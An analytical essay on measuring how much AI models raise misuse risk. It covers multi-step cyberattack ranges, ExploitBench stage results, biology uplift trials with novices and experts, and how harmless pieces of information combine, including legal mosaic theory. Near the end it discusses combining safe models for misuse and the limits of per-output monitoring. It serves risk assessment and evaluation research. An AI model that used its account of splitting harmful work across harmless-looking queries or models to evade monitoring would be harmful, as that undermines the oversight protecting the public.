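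In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks used, Cybench and BountyBench. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Of fourteen categories of attacker activity, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or strong ones more than weak ones.

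These findings depend heavily on estimates by language models. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts made the estimates for the other scenarios, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. The models' probabilities were close to the humans', but the models often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

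The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. These estimates are multiplied together, so if one expert expects twice as many attempts and another expects twenty times as many, their estimates of total harm will differ tenfold even if they agree about everything else.

The order in which researchers average and multiply the experts' estimates also affects the result. Suppose one expert gives each step of a two-step attack a 0.1 chance of success and another gives each step 0.5. Averaging the estimates for each step and then multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging gives (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13. The second result is higher because the expert who gives one step a higher chance also gives the other a higher chance. Murray and colleagues preserve this link by simulating each expert's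 view separately before combining them.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Unlike expert estimates, cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practicing attacks) can partly test whether real attempts behave like chains of separate steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

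In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all the steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps, according to Anterola and colleagues.

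Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview with an average of 22 steps and 6 completions in 10, but these figures come from different versions of the model. Together they make it look three times as successful as GPT-5.5 with the same average progress. The version that averaged 22 steps finished three times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished six times and that GPT-5.5 had 3 completions in 10, so most of the apparent difference disappears when the versions are considered separately.

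The results can still test a simple form of the product rule, in which every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. To finish all 32 steps 30% of the time, a model would need a 0.963 chance of passing each one, since 0.963³² is about 0.30. It would complete an average of 0.963 + 0.963² + … + 0.963³² steps, or about 18. The table compares such predictions with the results. Its last two rows come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart.

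| Model | Full completions | Average steps completed | Average predicted by equally hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 22 | 15.5 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | 18.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 12.1 |
| Leading US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | 24.9 and 26.8 |

(The assessment does not state outright that the US models with an average of 28.5 steps are the ones that finished six and seven times, but they probably are.)

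In every row, the models got further on average than their completion rates predict. For the first version of Mythos Preview, the three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps completed across all ten runs, so the seven failed runs averaged almost 18 steps each. They would have averaged about 12 if all steps were equally hard. This suggests that the early steps are easier and that failures cluster later in the chain.

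No single row is strong evidence for this. With ten runs, chance alone would typically move the average by three or four steps, about the size of the gap for Mythos Preview. But the four gaps are all in the same direction, and there is a plausible reason for them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. All four rows concern one simulated network, though, so they can't show where attacks on other networks fail.

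A model may stall partway through an attack even when the next step isn't too hard for it. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that such a stall could reflect either a missing skill or an inability to keep a long plan on track.

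A model can also run out of tokens, the units in which it reads and writes. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that three of the five models they examined on this range were still making progress at that limit. The newer version of Mythos Preview had leveled off at a high average, but short of full completion.

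When the steps of an attack share one token allowance, a model that finishes the early steps quickly has more tokens left for the later ones. Improving an early step therefore also raises the chance of passing a later one, an interaction that the usual two-step example leaves out. Suppose help with the first step of the earlier example raises its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5, and the tokens saved raise the second step's chance from 0.1 to 0.2. The attack then succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 5% if only the first step's chance had changed.

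### Small samples and small improvements

Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that succeeds in 2 of 10 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They propose that developers strengthen safeguards once the lower confidence limit for a model's success rate on the range is above zero, so that a single noisy result does not lead them to do so.

The rule doesn't achieve this, because the type of lower limit it uses is above zero whenever a model finishes at least once. With 1 completion in 10, as for Kimi K3, the lower limit is about 0.3%, so one lucky run would be enough to satisfy the rule. If the rule required a lower limit above 5%, a model would need at least 3 completions in 10.

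In a long chain, a small improvement at every step also greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 2 runs in 10 would require a 0.951 chance of passing each step, and finishing 6 in 10 would require 0.984. A gain of about three percentage points per step would triple the completion rate. An evaluator who tested the steps one at a time could easily miss that gain, because measuring it precisely would take thousands of trials per step.

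### Where attempts fail

*ExploitBench* (2026) shows the individual stages more directly. It gives models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser, and records how far each attempt gets, from reaching the faulty code to full control over what the program runs. For each of two models, the table shows the number of flaws on which the model reached each of six stages. The percentages assume that the flaws counted at each stage were also counted at the stage before.

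| Stage | Mythos Preview | Share passing from previous stage | GPT-5.5 | Share passing from previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | – | 41 | – |
| 2 | 37 | 90% | 27 | 66% |
| 3 | 35 | 95% | 13 | 48% |
| 4 | 21 | 60% | 2 | 15% |
| 5 | 18 | 86% | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 18 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The fourth stage is the main bottleneck for Mythos Preview and stops most of GPT-5.5's remaining attempts too. (GPT-5.5's last two percentages rest on two flaws and one, so they mean little.)

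In a coached version of the test, both models reached an earlier stage on more flaws but, unexpectedly, a later stage on fewer. Mythos Preview reached the fourth stage on 27 flaws instead of 21. At its uncoached success rate for the remaining stages, it would have reached the end on about 23, but it did so on only 16, down from 18 without coaching. GPT-5.5 reached the third stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, but the fourth on only 1 instead of 2.

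The differences at the end are small enough to be due to chance. Still, gains at an early stage might not carry through to later ones, because the extra attempts that get past it probably involve harder flaws or less complete work, so a smaller share of them pass the next stage. If so, an evaluator who raises only one probability in the product will overestimate the uplift.

The opposite error is also possible. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on 1,148 simulated networks, each with three targets that a model had to reach in order. Its sample is much larger than AISI's, but each run lasted at most an hour. GPT-5.6 Luna reached all three targets in 23.5% of runs and completed 32.9% of the chain on average. If the three steps were equally hard, it would have completed about 41%. In its failed runs, it reached about 0.4 targets on average, so most of those runs ended before it reached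 the first.

Here the failures cluster at the start, the reverse of the pattern in The Last Ones. Perhaps the first target is usually the hardest, or the model may be able to handle some networks from start to finish and others not at all. Suppose its chance of success at every step is 0.9 on half of the networks and 0.1 on the other half. Testing each step separately would give an average of 0.5, and multiplying the averages would predict success in 12.5% of three-step attacks. The true figure would be 36.5%, because the same networks are easy at every step.

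Multiplying scores from separate tests can thus underestimate the chance of success. It can also overestimate it, because a chain requires a model to carry results from one step to the next and recover from its own mistakes. According to *CyScenarioBench*, the security company Irregular's test of multi-step attacks, models commonly do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 single tasks but had an average success rate of 59% on multi-step scenarios. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts any task that the model solved at least once. A fair comparison would use the success rate per attempt for both.

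Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model of cyberattacks neglects correlation between stages. Multiplying the stages' probabilities is still correct, but only if each probability comes from attempts that passed the earlier stages. Evaluators can get these probabilities by running whole attacks and recording where each one stops, as *ExploitBench* does. A score that adds up the stages completed doesn't measure the chance that a whole attack succeeds. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark without gaining full control on any of the 41 flaws.

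### From a simulated network to a real one

The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. If gaining access has a 5% chance of success and completing the range then has a 60% chance, the whole attack has a 3% chance. That would deter someone with a single target, but a criminal who could attack 1,000 similar companies would expect to succeed against about 30 of them.

The range also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Defenders could interrupt an attack at any step, so even a small chance of detection at each one becomes a much larger chance over the whole attack. If defenders had a 2% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, it would get past them only 52% of the time, which would cut a 60% success rate to 31%. Detection would also make retrying harder, since a company that notices one failed attack may fix the weakness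 before the next.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes newer models solving a network that is more secure than this range and has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

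A jump from none to all does not require an equally large jump in every skill. In a chain of 32 equally hard steps, raising the chance of passing each from 0.90 to 0.99 would raise the completion rate from 3% to 72%. A single bottleneck that only the newer models could pass would have the same effect. Because no path was planted, the newer models may also have had several possible routes, so that one failure did not end the attack. AISI found that these models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools in a way it had not seen on earlier ranges. This fits a new ability better than a slight gain in reliability.

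This test also lacked some required steps. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. In the product formula, a missing step counts as one that always succeeds. If the models would have passed that step half of the time, their success rate should be half the measured rate. The network had automated protection software but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards.

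AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who could supply some of what a model lacks. In *RangeFactory*, giving the models more information about the task raised Kimi K3's success rate from 15.4% to 55.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 4.5% to 23.5%. The weaker model's rate rose by a larger factor (5.2 against 3.6), but the stronger model gained about twice as many percentage points. Controlled trials are needed to find out whether people with different levels of skill gain from an AI system in the same way, and most such trials have been in biology.

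Once models nearly always succeed, success rates can no longer show whether newer models are more dangerous. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate on the Zero Energy range, but the typical successful run cost USD 429 with the first and USD 168 with the second. At those prices, USD 10,000 would pay for about 23 attacks with GPT-6 Astra and about 60 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so an attacker with a fixed budget could do more than twice as much damage with the newer model.

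## What trials in biology show about uplift at several steps

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

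Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and supplies to use. The five tasks together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

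Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have reduced completion by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

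| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a one-sided P value of 0.059. The AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who keep attending are no longer a random sample of those who started.

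### Why the gains at each task don't simply multiply

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that gain multiplied over three tasks, AI would nearly triple the chance of completing all of them, since 1.42³ is about 2.9. But using the same model, they estimate that AI multiplies the chance of completing the core sequence by only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

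Part of the gap arises because the 1.42 ratio is for a hypothetical new task rather than the three that people had to complete. The observed ratios for those three multiply to only 1.62, because the AI group did slightly worse at DNA assembly. A fixed ratio also can't apply to every task. More than three-quarters of the internet group passed the warm-up, so AI could have raised that rate by a factor of 1.29 at most.

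A larger part of the gap probably comes from the same people succeeding at several tasks. Suppose 10% of people can do all three tasks and the rest can do none, and AI raises the capable share to 14.2%. The success rate rises by a factor of 1.42 both for each task and for the whole workflow, because the same people pass every time. If success at each task were independent of the others, the chance of completing all three would rise from 0.10% to 0.29%, which is the 2.9-fold increase.

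The trial's results look much more like the first case. Multiplying the three success rates predicts that about 1.2% of the internet group and 2% of the AI group would finish, but 6.6% and 5.2% did. Statistical models that allowed some participants to be more able than others also predicted the results much better than models that did not. Some of the clustering has simpler causes. The 25 people who left early or missed many sessions had a lower chance of success on each task, and nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture.

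Active Site, in its own summary, describes success at all three tasks as the product of the success rates for each. That is correct only if each rate counts just the people who passed the earlier tasks. The published figures are enough to work these conditional rates out:

| Stage | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Virus production, among those who passed cell culture | 9 of 42 (21%) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 1.23 |
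| DNA assembly, among those who passed both | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 0.51 |
| All three | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

The AI group was ahead after two tasks and lost its lead at the third. This is weak evidence that AI made DNA assembly harder, since chance could easily produce a difference between 5 of 9 people without AI and 4 of 14 with it. The people who reached the third task may also have differed between the groups, because random assignment ensures a fair comparison only among everyone who started. If AI helps less able people through the first two tasks, those who reach the third with AI will be less able on average than those who reach it without AI.

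An evaluator who tested DNA assembly on new volunteers would therefore get a ratio close to the 0.85 for all participants, not the 0.51 for those who had passed the other two tasks.

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the three tasks without AI, which multiply to 13%. They predicted that 18.8% of people would finish all three, because they assumed that those who succeeded at cell culture would be more likely to succeed at virus production. Multiplying also magnifies uncertainty. Cubing the ends of the interval for a typical task gives a range from 0.4 to 18, which is too wide to guide a decision.

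The trial can't show directly whether help at one step makes help at another more valuable. Testing that would take four groups, with AI available for one task, for a second task, for both or for neither, but Active Site gave people AI for every task or for none. It also supplied the DNA needed for virus production, so a mistake in the DNA assembly task did not carry over to the next task as it would in a real workflow.

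### Getting further without finishing

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. A larger share of the AI group reached each step except the final one in DNA assembly. For each task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

The result of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the four before it. If AI only led more people to start, the AI group could still be ahead at every later step. Hong and colleagues found that more people with AI started, and they suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. Some of this progress might have led to completed tasks with more time, but the trial was too short to test that.

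Intermediate milestones can also mislead evaluators. Fourteen people in the AI group succeeded at virus production, but only ten in the group met the quality milestone the researchers had set for earlier in the task. At least four therefore succeeded without meeting it. An evaluator who treated the milestone as a required step would have underestimated the chance of success.

### Larger gains on a computer

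Novices gain much more from AI when the work is answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models and others only the internet. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Experts had also been tested on four of the sets, with less time and no AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

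Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. This is a gain of about 12 percentage points, compared with an average of 5 across Active Site's five laboratory tasks and 13.6 for cell culture alone. The gap between computer and laboratory results is real, but its size depends partly on the scale used. In percentage points, the best laboratory result is similar to the average computer result.

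Only one test set showed no gain from AI, with scores of 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. Everyone who attempted it received the scientific paper on which the problem was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI normally helps by finding such papers, so it had little left to add. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. If they are right, the paper and the AI were alternative sources of the same information, so having one made the other less useful.

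AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models averaged 0.49, while novices with AI averaged 0.25. The novices' ability to use the models therefore also limited their scores. Active Site's participants may have had the same problem, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

### Whether practical skill limits the effect of information

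A common argument against reading too much into these scores is that attackers mostly lack practical skill, not information. In a discussion published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, one speaker compares laboratory work to a trade learned through apprenticeship and says that having a recipe doesn't enable anyone to bake a soufflé. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a series based on conversations with experienced biosecurity professionals, accepts that AI makes some steps cheaper and easier but asks why attacks remain so rare. If every step is required, perfect information can't raise the chance of success above the chance of getting the physical work right.

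The Active Site trial supports part of this argument. Few people finished in either group, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that videos teach manual technique better than text does.

However, the clearest obstacle was choosing the right sequences and supplies, not practical skill. Researchers had expected novices to struggle with cell culture because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. AI also raised the success rate by more percentage points on cell culture than on any other task. It failed to help with DNA assembly, which depends more on choosing sequences and supplies, and the models often got these wrong. People with AI requested their first supplies sooner than people without it but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Better models could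 remove that obstacle without improving anyone's practical skill.

There are also ways around a difficult step. Second Thoughts points out that laboratory work is not the only route to a pathogen. Hong and colleagues expect that tools for automating laboratory work could make AI more useful than it was in their trial.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that making several steps of an attack easier at once has much the same effect as reducing the number of steps. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, could make four of them easier. They describe these judgments as subjective and did not test the model with human participants. They report that other researchers doubt such tools add much to real-world risk.

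Their argument builds on a mathematical model from Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). Its actors range from a great many weak ones to a few very powerful ones, and more powerful actors are more likely to pass each step. The steps are independent for any given actor, but across the population, actors who pass one step are more likely to pass the others, much as in the Active Site trial.

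Sandberg and Nelson find that when an attack takes many steps, the likeliest perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. As the number of steps falls, a weak actor quickly becomes the likelier perpetrator. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 1,000 novices each have a 0.1 chance of passing each step and ten expert groups each have a 0.9 chance. On average, one novice and about seven expert groups would complete a three-step attack, while 100 novices and nine expert groups would complete a one-step attack.

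| Required steps | Expected successes among 1,000 novices | Expected successes among ten expert groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 4.8 |

A tool that makes steps easier helps novices much less than one that performs the steps for them. If a tool doubled the novices' chance at four of the seven steps, their expected successes would rise sixteenfold, but only to 0.0016. If the same tool raised the experts' chance at those steps from 0.9 to 0.95, their expected successes would rise from 4.8 to 5.9, a much smaller relative gain but many more expected attacks. If the tool performed the four steps outright, only three would remain, and novices would start to add meaningfully to the expected number of successful attacks.

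Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. This supports the bottleneck argument, but it also means that people who can already do the hardest step have the most to gain from help with the rest.

### Trials with experts

Developers have run several trials with people trained in biology, but these tested only written plans. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the results are consistent with AI helping skilled people more in absolute terms.

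Later models have produced clearer results. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a planning task on which experts with the model did 1.97 times as well as experts with only the internet. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a 33-participant trial in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without. Even the best plans were not fully workable, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of success.

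These trials do not show what experts could do with AI in a laboratory. Active Site found no sign that AI helped participants with more biology experience any more or less at cell culture, but all the participants were novices. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that researchers should start piloting expert trials now, because it is harder to recruit teams of experts and to define success when the work is new. The evidence on biological misuse remains so thin that Anterola and colleagues decided they could not justify a numerical limit for biology.

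Trial results also go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the models its participants used are now several generations old. On AISI's Zero Energy range, success rates rose from zero to 100% between two generations of OpenAI's models. Success rates in laboratory work may not change that fast, but a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

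The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and puts the cost of this one at USD 1.9 million. A repeat would have to be larger to settle the main question. If 6.6% of people finish without AI, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It would need about 2,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting the 1.32-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimate.

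## How harmless pieces of information combine

Each task in the biology trial had its own success rate, which AI could raise or lower. A piece of information, by contrast, may have no measurable effect until someone combines it with another. An evaluator who scores two such pieces separately gives each a zero, and no formula can calculate their combined harm from those scores.

### A secret made from two coin tosses

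The smallest example comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. Someone tosses two fair coins, X and Y, and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. The secret, T, is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Computer scientists call this operation exclusive-or.

| X | Y | Secret T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

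All four rows are equally likely. If X is 1, only the last two rows remain, and the secret is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. Someone who sees only X or only Y therefore still has a 50% chance of guessing the secret. Someone who sees both coins knows it.

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls this the canonical example of synergy and expresses it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. X and Y each carry 0 bits of information about the secret on their own, but together they carry 1 bit.

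Two zeros give zero whether an evaluator adds them, multiplies them, takes the larger or calculates their union. No formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the pair that reveals the secret from two coins that have nothing to do with it, because those coins would also score zero and zero. Even the chemicals that did harm together at individually ineffective doses were easier to assess, because each one's dose–response curve helped to predict the effect of the mixture.

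People use this property to protect secrets. To split the safe combination 7305 between two directors, a company could give one a random number, such as 2918, and the other the difference, 4387. (If the difference is negative, the company adds 10,000.) Either number alone leaves all 10,000 combinations equally likely.

### Synergy, redundancy and unique information

Synergy is information that two pieces provide only in combination. Redundant information is available from either piece alone, and unique information is available from only one of them. The table gives a simple case of each, adapted from *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025).

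| Case | X alone | Y alone | Both | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y are both copies of the secret | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| The secret is the results of two separate tosses, X and Y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | Unique |
| The secret is whether X and Y differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

The first two cases have the same separate scores but different totals, so the scores can mislead even when they aren't zero.

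Synergy and redundancy can also cancel out. Suppose two documents each record the results of two coin tosses. The first toss is the same one in both documents, and the second is a separate toss in each. The secret has two parts: the result of the shared toss, and whether the results of the other two tosses differ. Each document alone reveals 1 bit of the secret, and together they reveal 2. The documents look additive, but they contain one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy.

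Subtracting the information two sources provide separately from the information they provide together gives synergy minus redundancy, not either quantity alone. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that standard information theory cannot separate the two, so researchers must first choose a definition of synergy, redundancy or unique information. Different definitions can give different amounts of synergy for the same data, just as different reference models can in toxicology.

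None of these measures says how bad it is for someone to learn the secret. An evaluator still has to judge severity separately.

In real cases, unlike the coin tosses, each piece of information usually reveals a little on its own. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests AI agents that each hold one harmless table. One table might match customer numbers to names, and another might match them to products. If one of the products is a drug for a particular illness, anyone who joins the two tables learns who probably has the illness. The product table alone reveals how many customers have it, but not who they are.

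*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers agents that pass their work along a chain. Even if each agent keeps to a limit on how much its output reveals about its own sensitive data, the whole chain can leak much more.

### Secrets made of public facts

Governments have long treated some collections of harmless facts as secret. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed an additional association or relationship that met the standards for classification and that the individual items did not already reveal. The second condition is close to the definition of synergy.

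Intelligence agencies call the same idea the mosaic theory, because tiles that show little individually can form a picture together. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to MKULTRA, a CIA research program on brainwashing and interrogation. The court let the agency withhold the names of the researchers and their institutions. An institution's name reveals little by itself, but someone who knew the field could often work out from it which scientists had been involved.

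Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the outcome but objected that the court's reasoning made the protected class of information "boundless". He wrote that almost anything in the CIA's files, even road maps and telephone books, might help an observer discover a source.

The coin example shows why this objection is serious. Given any coin toss and any one-bit secret, a second bit that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match will reveal the secret to anyone who also knows the toss. Every fact is therefore half of some possible mosaic, so the mere possibility of a harmful combination can't justify withholding anything. Officials also need to show that the other half exists and that an adversary could get it.

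Courts have not always demanded this. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes a ruling that closed the immigration hearings of people detained after September 11, 2001. The court reasoned that information presented at a public hearing could help terrorists evade detection, and that the absence of information could show them what investigators had not yet discovered. By that reasoning, nothing a hearing might contain could count in favor of opening it.

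Few critics deny that harmless facts can become harmful when combined. Jaffer, in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), calls the mosaic theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), considers it essentially valid but finds that agencies have used it to make claims that nobody could disprove, and wants judges to examine such claims more closely.

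The Supreme Court replied in *Sims* that judges don't know the whole picture, and that even explaining why a fact is sensitive could give a foreign agency valuable information. This is a good reason not to explain the danger in public, but a weaker reason not to explain it to a judge. As Marshall pointed out, Congress had already changed the law on public access to government records so that judges could inspect disputed documents in private. The 2009 order also requires officials to be able to identify or describe the damage, and bars them from classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. These rules make a claim of danger specific enough to check, though they don't remove the risk of abuse.

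### A month of car journeys

American courts have also used the mosaic argument to protect people from the government. In *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. The suspect had driven on public roads, where anyone could have seen any one trip. A federal appeals court still ruled that the tracking was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. One of the court's examples was that a woman's visit to a gynecologist reveals little about her by itself, but reveals more when followed a few weeks later by a visit to a baby supply store.

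Four judges of the same court wanted to reconsider the ruling. Chief Judge David Sentelle's dissent in *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010) argues that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy on any single public trip, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". The arithmetic is correct, but information isn't necessarily additive. Sentelle accepted that a month of trips might reveal more than its parts. He denied only that this gave the driver a right to privacy, which is a legal question the coin example can't settle.

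Other critics asked how long tracking could last before it became unlawful. One, quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rules Against Long Term Warrantless GPS Tracking Of Suspect* (2010), wondered whether two weeks, a day or an hour would be too long, and found it odd that the first day of tracking could be lawful when it happened and become unlawful because the police continued. *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* answers that courts shouldn't refuse to draw a line just because doing so is difficult.

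In June 2026 the Supreme Court avoided setting a minimum period of phone location records that counts as a search. The police in *Chatrie v. United States* had obtained about two hours of a robbery suspect's records, and the court ruled that even this was a search. According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, one of its reasons was that a time limit would be unworkable. If four hours of records were a search, it would be unclear whether two two-hour periods fifteen minutes apart would be one too.

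Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that the ruling may in practice end the use of the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment cases. The court protected even records that cover a short period, partly because a single trip to a psychiatrist can be revealing, so courts have less need to decide how much information must be combined before the Fourth Amendment protects it. The court did not deny that facts can reveal more when combined.

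AI developers can't easily copy this solution. Police who need protected records can still ask a judge for a warrant, but a user whose harmless question is refused usually has no one to ask for permission.

### What to assess

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that models judged safe individually can enable misuse in combination. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to assess each output, a whole conversation, everything one user does on a service, or a model together with all the other tools people can get.

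| Unit | Combinations it can reveal | Cost in privacy | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | None | Low, because the company needs no history | Low if harmless pieces are allowed, very high if they are all refused |
| Conversation | Those within one conversation | Low, because the model already processes the conversation | Some false alarms |
| User | Those across conversations on one service | High, because the company must keep and search long records | More false alarms, and suspicion that follows a person |
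| All available tools | Those involving other models and public sources | None for tests before release, very high if companies pool user records | Possible limits on a model that is safe by itself |

False alarms increase faster than the number of outputs, because every new output can pair with all the earlier ones. A conversation with 20 answers contains 190 pairs, and a user's history of 1,000 answers contains 499,500. Suppose one pair in a million looks dangerous by coincidence. If the coincidences are independent, the conversation has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm and the user's history has a 39% chance. Researchers, doctors and journalists mostly work by combining facts, so a monitor that treated every unusual combination as suspicious would obstruct their work.

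Monitoring users also combines harmless pieces of information about them. A year of someone's questions about symptoms, debts and arguments at home could reveal far more than a month of their car journeys.

Developers can test a model alongside other available tools before release without using any user records. The results go out of date when another developer releases something new, so Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing for as long as their model is in use. This testing also raises the question of who is responsible, since a developer may have to restrict a useful model because of a weakness in someone else's.

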